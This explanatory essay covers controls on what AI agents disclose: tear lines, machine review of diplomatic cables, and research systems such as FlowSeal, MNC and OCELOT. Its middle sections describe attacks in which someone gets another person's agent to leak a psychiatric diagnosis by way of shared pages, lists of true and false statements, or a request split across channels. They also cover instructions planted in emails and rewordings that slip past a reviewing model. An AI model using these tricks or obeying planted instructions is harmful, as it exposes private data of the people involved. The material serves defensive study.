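Intelligence agencies have a standard procedure for writing a *tear line*, a portion of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from the line where a reader could tear off the part meant for wider circulation. The rules are in a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

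Under ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, an agency that wants a tear line must say what it will use the text for and who will receive it. It may propose wording, but the agency that wrote the report has to approve it. The answer normally takes up to seven days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A refusal must include a reason, and the requester can appeal.

Tear lines work best when the secret is how an agency knows something and the reader needs only what it knows. Police protecting a port need to know that somebody plans to attack it, but not which informer said so. The supplier's first question is similar, because the supplier needs the date and the company wants to protect the reason. The question about a five-year contract can't be split this way, because the planned closure is both the secret and the answer.

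Agencies must issue many threat reports with tear lines already attached. A company could do the same. The manager who writes the Lindqvist memo could add a line for suppliers, "Gothenburg can take deliveries from 20 March", and the assistant could send that line instead of writing a summary. The supplier's question would then not influence the wording.

US courts review summaries of classified evidence for a different purpose, which is to check that they don't leave out too much. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can ask the judge in a criminal case for permission to give the defence a summary in place of a classified document. The government itself checks that the summary doesn't reveal too much. At trial, the judge must agree if the summary gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. If the judge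 rejects the summary and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charges.

People who review an agent's messages for leaks could easily forget to check that the messages are also accurate. "The delay is due to routine maintenance" would reveal nothing about Lindqvist or the closure, but it is false. ODNI's directive requires a tear line to be consistent with the facts and judgements in the original report.

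All of these reviewers have information that a summarising model usually lacks. An intelligence agency knows who its informers are, so it can tell which harmless-looking details would expose them. The personnel director may know that the supplier's manager used to work at the Gothenburg lab, or that a colleague told the same firm something about staffing last week. The company could put some of this information in the model's context, but that would give the model more secrets to leak, and much of the information isn't written down.

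### Machine review of diplomatic cables

People can't review everything. Classified US records of lasting historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency exempts them, so agencies must review them before then. The State Department reviews over 100,000 diplomatic cables (reports to and from embassies) a year and expects more than 650,000 a year by 2030. Since 2023 it has used machine learning for part of this work.

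*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sorts existing cables and writes no text of its own. It scores each cable from 0 to 1 according to whether the cable looks more like those that people released in the past or those they withheld. In the paper's diagram, the department releases cables that score below 0.10 and withholds those above 0.90, and people read the rest. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) had already found that subject matter helps predict secrecy. In nearly a million cables from the 1970s, those about international negotiations or military operations were more likely to be classified.

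Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review programme, reported the first results in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The department trained the model on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on those from 1997. The model was right in 99.29 per cent of its decisions to release and 81.43 per cent of its decisions to withhold. It then sorted all 121,536 cables from 1998 in 20 minutes. It would have released 72,891 and withheld 1,427, and it left 47,218 undecided, partly because it had difficulty with other agencies' information.

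People checked a sample of the releases and all the decisions to withhold. After the department retrained the model on their answers, the share left undecided fell from 39 to 8 per cent, and people checked again.

| Check by people | Releases checked | Agreement, per cent | Withheld cables checked | Agreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First predictions | 1,587 | 99.9 | 1,427 | 86.9 |
| After retraining | 2,037 | 99.5 | 405 | 58.1 |

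Stehle and colleagues traced the figure of 58.1 per cent to an error by the people rather than the model. The people had misread the guidance on what to withhold, and comparing their decisions with the model's exposed the mistake. People ultimately decided about 20 per cent of the cables, including every one the department withheld, and the department accepted the model's decision to release the rest.

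The agreement on releases makes the model look safer than it is, because almost all the cables were harmless. The department withheld only 2 per cent on its own account, so a program that released everything would have been right 98 per cent of the time. Federal News Network reported the claim that the model is 97 per cent as accurate as people, but this is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

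The share of sensitive cables that the model released would be a more useful figure. The department relied on the model's decision to release about 97,000 cables. If people would have disagreed with 0.5 per cent of those decisions, about 490 of the released cables were sensitive. The department withheld about 2,400, so the model would have missed roughly one sensitive cable in six. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on about ten disagreements in a sample of 2,037. Such a rate may be tolerable for cables that are 25 years old, but probably not for current personnel files.

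By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department said that people would always check quality, decide the cables the model is unsure of, label training data where necessary and watch for changes in subject matter. In March 2025 the State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) said that it was still publishing cables from 1997 that it had reviewed with this technology. (FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records.)

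Interest has since spread to redaction, in which a reviewer removes the sensitive parts of a document and releases the rest. The National Archives' *2026 NexGen FOIA Tech 3.0 Showcase* (2026) announced an event for agencies to look at AI tools for handling FOIA requests, including tools that collect records for redaction review. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, September 2026) reported that such use might lead the government to withhold even more. A critic quoted by FedScoop had said that automated redaction "almost guarantees" that the Department of Homeland Security will remove too much. The cable figures give this worry some support, since the model was wrong far more often when it withheld a cable than when it released one.

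The cable programme is only a partial guide to reviewing summaries. Its model had years of decisions about consistently formatted documents to learn from, and few companies have such an archive for messages to suppliers. An agent's summary is also a new text, and the sensitive part may be a single phrase rather than the subject.

### A model that answers "safe" or "blocked"

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present a system called FlowSeal in which a model reviews an agent's messages before they go out. It works as follows:

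1. The software keeps a list of protected records and tracks which ones the agent has read.
2. Whenever the agent tries to send or share something, ordinary code intercepts it and looks up the recipient. It lets the message through if the record's owner trusts the recipient, and stops it if the owner has blacklisted the recipient.
3. For anybody else, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text, and nothing else. It must answer SAFE if the text contains no information derivable from any record. If the text reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises one, the answer must be BLOCKED.
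4. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for permission.

The reviewing model answers in one word because an explanation might itself reveal the secret.

Shim and colleagues write the rule as a formula. The agent may send content c to destination d only if

label(c) ⊑ label(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE,

where ⊑ means "is no stricter than" and declassify is the reviewing model. They prove that no protected information reaches an outsider unless this model wrongly answers SAFE. The proof therefore guarantees that the review takes place, but not that its verdict is right.

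It matters that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation, because an attacker can use it to disguise a request. In the paper's main example, a woman wants to learn her ex-husband's psychiatric diagnosis from another person's agent. Shim and colleagues tested three ways for her to get it without openly asking. She can share a page and invite the agent to fill in its part. She can list true and false statements about him and ask the agent to delete the false ones, so that the agent reveals the truth without writing anything. Or she can ask for the details on a shared page and tell the agent by email to reply only "completed".

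The table shows the percentage of protected items that leaked. The first defence gives the agent detailed instructions to verify identities and obtain the owner's consent before sharing information.

| Attack | Instructions to the agent | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Delete the false statements | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split the request between two channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

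In all the simulated tests, including some with attacks from earlier research, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of items. The agent succeeded on 72.4 per cent of harmless requests, such as those for general advice on supporting somebody's mental health. It succeeded on only 44.7 per cent with the detailed instructions, and on 75.9 per cent with a simpler set.

Shim and colleagues also replaced the reviewing model with fixed answers, which gives some idea of how often that model blocks harmless messages. When the answer was always SAFE, the agent completed 79.4 per cent of the harmless tasks, but the shared-page attack obtained 24.9 per cent of protected items. False blocks therefore seem to have made about 7 tasks in 100 fail. The number of blocked messages was probably higher, since the agent could rewrite a message and try again. When the answer was always BLOCKED, the agent completed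 no tasks, but 1.3 per cent of items still counted as leaked. This suggests that the measurements are off by about a percentage point, and that the difference between 0.5 and 2 per cent means little.

If the reviewing model followed its rule strictly, it would block even "20 March is possible", because the date follows from the memo. Despite its name, the declassify function therefore releases only text that was never secret. Like the tools that remove unnecessary labels, it can't replace the personnel director's decision about the date.

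In FlowSeal, the actual declassification happens when an owner gives permission, and this step worked poorly. In a test where owners agreed whenever the agent asked, only 32.7 per cent of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61 to 86 per cent under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for permission less often, 0.71 times per run instead of about once, but that difference seems too small to account for the whole gap.

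The reviewing model's main weakness is paraphrase. Shim and colleagues report that it can miss sensitive values when the agent rewords them or embeds them in a longer sentence, while it sometimes blocks a message that merely names a protected record. Their test on real Gmail and Notion accounts counted only word-for-word leaks, so its finding that FlowSeal leaked nothing doesn't show how well the reviewer catches paraphrases. Retries make a leak more likely. If the reviewer misses a particular leak one time in 50 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits five different wordings has a nearly 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of getting at least one through.

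### Classifiers that can object but not approve

*Agent libOS* gives a model much less power. Its classifier, which is off by default, reports concerns about a request and its confidence, but cannot answer "allow". It can block an automatic permission or send the request to a person, but can't refuse the request permanently. Automatic permissions cover only a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading a file or comparing two versions of it.

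If FlowSeal's reviewer wrongly answers SAFE, the secret goes out, whereas *Agent libOS* still applies all its other rules when its classifier overlooks a problem, and still sends highly sensitive text that needs special permission to a person. However, people have to read more messages. If an assistant sent 2,000 messages a day and each took two minutes to review, reading them all would take about 67 hours, or a full working day for more than eight people.

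A person's approval in *Agent libOS* covers only one recipient and one exact text, so the agent can't get approval for "20 March is possible" and then add "once her treatment ends". It also can't send the approved sentence to a second supplier, or use the approval after it expires or after somebody has changed the memo. The memo keeps its label, so the next message about it needs its own approval. FlowSeal's consent is broader because an owner authorises a recipient for a record, not for a particular wording.

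*Agent libOS* also treats permission to disclose a text separately from trust in its sources. If an operation requires trustworthy sources, a person's approval to disclose the text doesn't remove that requirement. This helps against an attacker who plants instructions in an email to steer a summary, because a reviewer who sees only a plausible summary may not realise that an outsider shaped it. The paper tests whether the software enforces its rules, but not how well people judge the texts they approve.

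### What a reviewer can miss

A reviewer may read every word correctly and still misjudge what the text reveals, because that depends on what the recipient already knows. "The deputy will sign for deliveries until further notice" is harmless to most people, but not to a supplier who has heard that the head of the lab was unwell. The tear-line procedure deals with part of this by requiring requesters to name the recipients. FlowSeal's reviewing model doesn't receive the recipient's name. This matters less under FlowSeal's strict rule, since text unrelated to the records should be safe for anyone, but a reviewer who wants to approve the delivery date needs to know who is asking.

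Reviewing texts one at a time also hides what they reveal together. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split one protected fact across several messages, each of which passes the check. Similarly, if one reviewer blacks out the patient's name in one copy of a document and another reviewer blacks out the diagnosis in a second copy, anybody with both copies has the whole record. The State Department's tool for matching new requests to earlier ones is meant mainly to save work, but it also helps prevent such inconsistent redactions, because Stehle and colleagues want reviewers to process each document once and publish one set of redactions. The company could likewise show its reviewer everything it has already told the supplier.

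People also become careless when they read hundreds of acceptable texts in a row. Psychologists have found that people who search images for rare targets miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones, and the same may well be true of rare leaks in routine messages. An agent that usually writes good summaries could therefore make its reviewer worse at catching leaks. One remedy is to add some texts with known leaks and measure how many the reviewer catches.

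A second model doesn't tire, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an assistant leaks something in 10 per cent of its messages and a reviewing model catches 95 per cent of leaks. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5 per cent of messages go out with a leak. But if the assistant wrote "away until 14 March" because it didn't classify this as health information, a reviewer built on the same model may well classify it the same way, and then nearly all such leaks go out. Reviewers can also share a definition that is too narrow, as when Clio's auditor passed every description that exposed a disease because none identified a person. People can also make the same mistake as each other, as the misread guidance in the cable programme shows.

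These objections are good reasons not to rely on review for thousands of routine messages. They are weaker when only a few difficult messages need review, because the other methods so far can't judge what free prose means to a particular reader. A label records where the text came from. A measure of influence estimates how strongly the memo affected the wording, but not whether the result would hurt anyone. Differential privacy is useful only when the output draws on many people's data.

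The supplier's question about a five-year contract needs that kind of judgement. The company has to weigh the harm of revealing the closure early, including to staff who don't know about it, against the harm of letting the supplier commit to a lab that will soon close. Somebody with authority over both the contract and the announcement could postpone the signing or tell the supplier under a confidentiality agreement, but a reviewer who can only answer "safe" or "blocked" can do neither.

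## Releasing only fixed fields, for one purpose, within a limit

Suppliers mostly ask the scheduling assistant when they can deliver, so the company can decide once what an answer may contain and have software fill in the details each time. The assistant then writes no free prose that someone would have to review.

### How much an answer can carry

The *capacity* of a reply is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a reply of its form can carry. If the form allows N different replies,

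capacity = log₂ N.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight delivery slots carries at most 3. Two sentences of prose, or about 40 tokens, could carry up to about 624 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (40 × log₂ 50,000). Ordinary English carries only a fraction of that, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

These limits hold whatever the model does. Even if instructions hidden in an email fully control the model that picks the slot, the attacker gets at most 3 bits per reply. Reviewing a model's prose gives no comparable guarantee.

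The count has to include everything the recipient can see. If the assistant may also refuse, there are nine possible replies and the capacity rises to 3.2 bits. If the model may write the date as "20 March", "March 20", "20/3" or "20.3.", the choice of format adds 2 bits. The reply's arrival time can add more. Code that always writes the date in one format removes the 2 bits, but not the information carried by timing.

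Bits also add up over a conversation. Twenty yes-or-no answers can separate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to pick out one person in a city of a million. Repeating a question reveals nothing new if fixed code computes the answer and the memo hasn't changed, but new questions can reveal more.

A reply with a small capacity can still do harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether the Gothenburg lab will close or whether its head has cancer, while a 624-bit paragraph about parking may reveal nothing that matters. The limit also applies only on average. A yes-or-no reply can at most double a reader's average chance of guessing a secret, but a particular reply can raise it by much more. If a supplier thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the head of the lab has cancer, a truthful "yes" raises that estimate a hundredfold. A limit in bits is therefore useful for long secrets, such as access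 keys or customer lists, but nearly useless for a one-bit secret.

### Typed answers from an isolated model

FIDES, the system that carries labels through an agent's steps, can treat short answers less strictly than free text. To make this possible, Costa and colleagues add a second part to each label, which records the type of the value. They order the types by how much each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

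Here bool is a yes-or-no answer, enum is a choice from a fixed list, and string is free text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The software stores the emails in a variable, so the main model doesn't see their contents.
2. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. It specifies that the answer must be a bool.
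3. The software enforces this through *constrained decoding*, which lets the isolated model choose only tokens that fit the required form.
4. The main model reads the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the details of the event into another variable, and the main model passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

Costa and colleagues use this example to show how an agent can act on emails without exposing its main model to instructions hidden in them. They add that narrow outputs are less useful for smuggling data out. They tested neither benefit, because they left constrained decoding out of their experiments, considering it unnecessary for most of the tasks. The improvements they report in task completion therefore don't come from typed answers.

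The types also don't record how many answers an agent has received. Joining two bool labels gives another bool label, so text that an agent composes from twenty yes-or-no answers about the memo could still have type bool. A company that releases single bits needs to count them separately.

Nor does a narrow form make an answer true. An email could persuade the isolated model to report a meeting request that doesn't exist.

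### Values issued by trusted code

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives ordinary code the authority to release a value. In one example, a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The agent can legitimately use the log to decide which file to repair, but an attacker may have written part of it. The model can propose a file path, which trusted code converts to a standard form and checks against the repository. If the path passes, the code issues a *typed release*, a value that records its type, its origin and the one field it may fill. The agent can use the path to say which file to change, but not to choose a tool or mark the change as approved. The software rejects any field not listed in its policy.

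In 400 coding tasks, no value, change or tool call took effect without authorisation, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. Of the other 169, the software could not interpret the model's output in 73 and did not authorise the change in 61. In the remaining 35, the change took effect but didn't solve the task.

Santos-Grueiro's system prevents attacker-written text from influencing an agent's actions. It isn't designed to keep secrets from readers, and one of its rules would be wrong for that purpose. The rule lets an agent copy untrusted text into a comment, because text there is not allowed to trigger actions. Copying the Lindqvist memo into a comment would trigger nothing, but everyone who could read the comment could read the memo. A version for confidential data would have to close its free-text fields or give them the memo's label.

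Checking a value that the model proposes is also weaker than having code compute it. Suppose a model that has read the memo proposes a delivery date, and the code checks only that it is a working day within the next year. The model can choose from about 250 valid dates, so its choice can carry almost 8 bits about anything in the memo. If the code looks up the end of the leave and the next free slot, the model doesn't choose the date. It doesn't have to read the memo either, because it only needs to recognise that the supplier is asking for a date. The memo's restrictions then don't apply to the conversation, and the assistant can still answer questions about the width of the door.

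### A contract for every disclosure

A fixed form controls what the assistant sends, but not whether another agent forwards it, logs it or brings it up again months later. *Minimum-Necessary Communication*, the protocol that Xu and colleagues propose in *MNC*, attaches a contract with six terms to each disclosure:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ).

The table applies these terms to the supplier's question about the delivery.

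| Term | Meaning | Contract for the delivery date |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | Rebooking this delivery |
| r | Recipient | The supplier's scheduling agent |
| F | Permitted fields | Earliest delivery date |
| ℓ | Lifetime | One week |
| φ | Places it may go next, including logs | The supplier's order system |
| μ | Whether an agent may store it in memory | No |

The idea is older than language models. Lahjouji and Colaco describe *Hippocratic databases*, which attach purpose and consent to data and enforce them at each access, and *sticky policies*, which are conditions that travel with data from one organisation to another.

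In *MNC*, a *reference monitor* enforces the contract. This is software that every message, tool call, log entry and memory access must pass through. Anything an agent derives from a disclosure must have the same terms or tighter ones:

F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ.

An agent that copies the date into a calendar entry therefore can't keep the entry for longer than the date.

The protocol also chooses what to send. The application first produces a finite list of candidate messages, from a full explanation to a single time slot. A validator removes those that break the contract or omit something the recipient needs. The software then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk:

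d* = arg min R(d; H, Z), subject to valid(d) = 1 and need(d, p, r) = 1.

Here d is a candidate, H is the history of earlier disclosures, and Z is what is already public. The risk R can be computed by hand-written rules or a trained model. "Minimum necessary" therefore means the least risky sufficient candidate on the list, which may be riskier than a sufficient message that isn't on it.

A stricter version also limits the total. It charges each disclosure for the risk it adds:

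ΔR(d) = max{0, r(H + d, Z) − r(H, Z)},

where r is the estimated risk of a whole history, and H + d is the history with the new message added. Each charge must stay within a limit ε, and the sum of all charges within a budget B. No charge can be negative, so an agent can't earn back budget by sending something that confuses the reader.

If no candidate passes, the agent can hand the calculation to a trusted broker, which reads the private data and returns only an authorised result. Otherwise, the agent declines or asks the user.

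### What the contracts achieved

Xu and colleagues also tested the contracts in their experiment where attackers guess a private fact from agents' internal messages. They ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models, for 600 runs per method. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the best attacker's gain in accuracy over guessing from the public result alone.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
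|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Reference monitor only | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Rewrite messages to fit the task | 0.325 | 0.063 |
| Send only a short receipt | 0.528 | 0.035 |
| Contract for each message | 0.567 | 0.035 |
| Contract and total budget | 0.473 | 0.026 |
| Contract, budget and broker | 0.378 | 0.017 |

Contracts cut the attacker's gain from 0.326 to 0.035 and raised task success from 0.373 to 0.567. Sending only a receipt, a short message that confirms the result without explaining it, also cut the gain to 0.035, so nearly all the protection against guessing comes from the narrow form of the message rather than the terms attached to it. Task success may have risen partly because small models handle short messages better, in which case it would rise less with a stronger model.

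The contract's terms matter more after delivery. In Xu and colleagues' other experiment, which kept the text the same, contracts cut forbidden reuse from 0.999 to 0.004 and still let through 0.996 of the permitted deliveries. The plain reference monitor cut forbidden reuse to 0.008, so most of the effect comes from enforcing almost any such rules in software. But the monitor alone did little to stop revealing messages from reaching permitted recipients (0.246 in the table), so a company needs both the narrow form and the enforcement.

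A tighter budget improves privacy, but agents complete fewer tasks. In a separate comparison, agents with a budget of 1.0 completed 56.7% of tasks, and the attacker's gain was 0.048. Reducing the budget to 0.1 cut the gain to 0.012, but agents completed only 42.1% of tasks and declined about a quarter. Raising it to 2.0 increased the gain to 0.062 without improving task success. The budget is measured in units of estimated risk, not bits, so these values can't be applied outside this experiment.

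Some tasks can't be done with a receipt, because the recipient needs evidence that comes from the private data. On 400 cases designed to include such tasks, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the cases but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With contracts, exposure fell to 4.2% and completion to 68.4%, partly because agents declined 22.8% of the cases. Adding the budget and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%, but the agents sent 41.6% of the cases to the broker. Somebody therefore has to trust the broker with a great deal of private data. The recipient must also be able to use what the broker returns. In the main experiment, agents failed to adapt their plans 293 times with the broker and budget, compared with 102 times with contracts alone.

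The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind the strongest current agents. A stronger model might follow the privacy rules better, but a stronger attacker might also infer more from a receipt. The results also depend on candidate messages that the application's developers prepared. If those messages had included no feasible slot, the protocol might have been able to return only a redacted summary or no answer.

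In a further test on 50 scenarios, a model that wrote the permitted messages itself completed only 64 per cent of the tasks because it made mistakes in formatting and copying values. When code assembled the messages from the authorised fields, success rose to 100 per cent. A search for leaked values found none in either case. For short factual replies, fixed code can be safer and more reliable than a model.

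### Forwarding, storage and expiry

The reference monitor can enforce a contract only on channels that pass through it. The company can make its own agents delete the delivery date after a week, but it can't make the supplier's agents do so unless they run under a monitor that it trusts. Otherwise, the company has to rely on the supplier to follow the ban on storage in the contract above.

Agents can also disclose information before they have decided to. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that save time by sending tool calls they will probably need. Even if the agent then takes a different course, the outside service has received the call and can keep it. For example, an assistant planning the closure might ask a removal firm for prices in Gothenburg before anyone has approved the plan, and the firm would still know about the request if the assistant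 cancelled it. The check therefore has to come before the first call, because an expiry date can't undo an improper disclosure.

Within the company, software can restrict stored data and still keep it usable. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores an agent's results with their labels. When the agent plans a later task, its model receives only a description of each result, such as "delivery date for Gothenburg". The software fetches the value when it carries out the plan, and the original label still applies. With the labels enforced, later requests reused an available result in 89.9 per cent of the cases that needed one, compared with 95.4 per cent without enforcement. The descriptions themselves must be harmless, since "end of Lindqvist's cancer leave" would disclose the illness even with the date withheld.

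Strict enforcement reduced task success from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on single requests, and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on series of requests. Most of the loss came from rules that stop untrusted data from driving important actions, so protecting secrets alone would reduce success by less.

### Budgets for what a reader can infer

*MNC* measures risk on a scale of its own. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, budget leakage in bits. They compare the reader's best guess at a secret before and after a release:

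leakage = log₂ (highest probability of any value after / highest probability before).

If 16 values are equally likely and the release leaves only one, the leakage is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The system works as follows:

1. A small local model marks the sensitive pieces of an outgoing message and proposes what to do with each.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and looks up a price in bits for every piece. If the model has failed to label a piece that the rules cover, the code charges the highest price.
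3. The code multiplies the total by 1 for a service that needs the data, 2 for a recipient that is curious but not hostile, and 4 for a hostile one.
4. If the total for the task would exceed the budget, the code tries a less revealing version, and otherwise blocks the message or asks the user.

In Xie and Li's example, an agent with a budget of 4 bits books a flight. Sending the airline the passenger's name counts as 1.2 bits and the date of birth as 1.4, so the total is 2.6 bits and the booking goes through. At the rate for a curious recipient, the same two facts would count as 5.2 bits, which exceeds the budget. These values are only placeholders. Under the formula, a date of birth would count as nearly 15 bits if every date in an 80-year span seemed equally likely to the reader.

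The code can send a piece unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a fixed template, black it out or drop it. Xie and Li deliberately leave out paraphrase. They argue that a paraphrase has to keep the meaning the task needs, and that keeping this meaning also keeps the leak. This slightly overstates the problem, because a rewritten memo could keep the delivery date and lose the diagnosis. But the protection would then come from dropping the diagnosis, which the code can do without a paraphrase.

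On 500 test tasks that Xie and Li created, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits on average and completed 91.3 per cent. The better of two filters that check each message separately leaked 1.97 bits and completed 86.1 per cent. The budget alone doesn't explain the difference. When Xie and Li added a budget to an existing leakage monitor, which could only block a message or send it whole, leakage fell from 2.84 to 1.42 bits, but task success also fell, from 89.8 to 78.4 per cent. Less precise versions of a message let an agent stay within its budget and still send something useful.

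The recorded total never exceeded the budget in 22,585 runs, as the arithmetic guarantees. Whether the budget limits real leakage depends on the leakage estimates that make up the total. Xie and Li set these estimates by having two models guess secrets from released text, and aimed to cover the true leakage in 95 per cent of cases. The estimates covered it in 92.1 per cent of cases against two stronger models, and in 89.4 per cent on 200 tasks with labels from independent annotators.

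A budget in bits also fails to protect the shortest secrets. If the supplier considers closure and survival equally likely, revealing the closure leaks log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Even if each leaked bit counts as four, that fits a budget of 4 bits. OCELOT has separate rules about which facts a recipient needs, and those could still stop the message. Its budget also applies to a single task, so a supplier who opens ten enquiries could receive up to 40 bits if each leaked bit counts as one. To limit what the supplier learns, the company would have to keep a running total of leaked bits for each secret and recipient across all enquiries.

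In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) limit leakage during training instead. They study a chain of agents in which each agent has a secret and passes its output to the next. Training penalises each agent according to how much its output reveals about its own secret. In a test on medical questions with five agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut an attacker's success at guessing the secrets from 79 to 30 per cent, while correct answers fell from 87 to 81 per cent. Unlike OCELOT, the method keeps no running total and can't stop a particular message. It also requires access to the model's weights.

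Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that small leaks multiply along the chain. If each agent reveals at most ε about its own secret, and the secrets are independent, they prove that the final output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1) × ε about all of them. For five agents that is 31ε. But their own assumptions give a much lower limit. The last agent can reveal at most ε about its own secret, and it can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than it received from the agent before it. Applying this to each agent in turn gives

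total leakage ≤ N × ε,

or 5ε for five agents. The leaks add up but don't multiply. In the experiments, leakage did rise with the length of the chain, but the measure was the average amount each agent revealed about its own secret, so it isn't evidence of multiplication either.

It is unclear how much a running total matters in practice. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed exchanges between agents over as many as 20 turns and counted each protected value when it first appeared. Across all channels, 62.2 per cent of these first disclosures came between the first and third turns, and disclosures did not appear to accumulate steadily. If that is typical, a good check on the first few messages prevents more leaks than a budget that starts to restrict messages only after 20. But the study did not count conclusions that a reader could draw by combining harmless messages, as with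 the two averages that reveal one employee's pay. Detecting that kind of leak requires a record of earlier messages.

### Which of the supplier's questions fit

For the Lindqvist memo, the company could set up a small service that takes an order number and returns one of eight weekly slots. Code would look up when the leave ends, check the order book, and put the date in a fixed sentence. The table shows how much such fixed answers would cover.

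| The supplier asks | Fixed answer | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| When can we deliver? | One of eight weekly slots | 3 bits |
| Is 20 March still possible? | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Why has the delivery moved? | "We don't give reasons for schedule changes" | 0 bits |
| Will the lab need deliveries for the next five years? | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Can you send us the memo in English? | None | None |
| Is there anything else our driver should know? | None | None |

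The first two answers give the supplier what it needs, but a supplier who suspects that the date depends on somebody's return also learns roughly when that will be, and repeated changes may hint at the reason. The company could reduce this by announcing new dates only once a month, but a lorry might then arrive when nobody can receive it.

The refusal to give reasons reveals information unless it is the same in every case, as with an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that records exist.

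The request for a translation can't be reduced to fixed fields, because the supplier wants the whole memo. The driver's question is open-ended, and the useful answer might be something nobody thought to include as a field, such as a broken lift or a new entrance. The company can add fields as such questions recur, but somebody has to decide what each one may reveal. Until then, the assistant has to decline the question or pass it to a person.

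The question about the next five years fits the form but is the most dangerous in the table. A truthful "no" reveals the closure in one bit, and a "yes" would be a lie. A broker could hide the memo from the assistant, but it would still have to return the same bit. The company could avoid the disclosure by offering every supplier at every lab a contract of at most one year, because that answer would be the same whether or not Gothenburg were closing. It would then lose the benefit of long contracts at the labs that are staying open.
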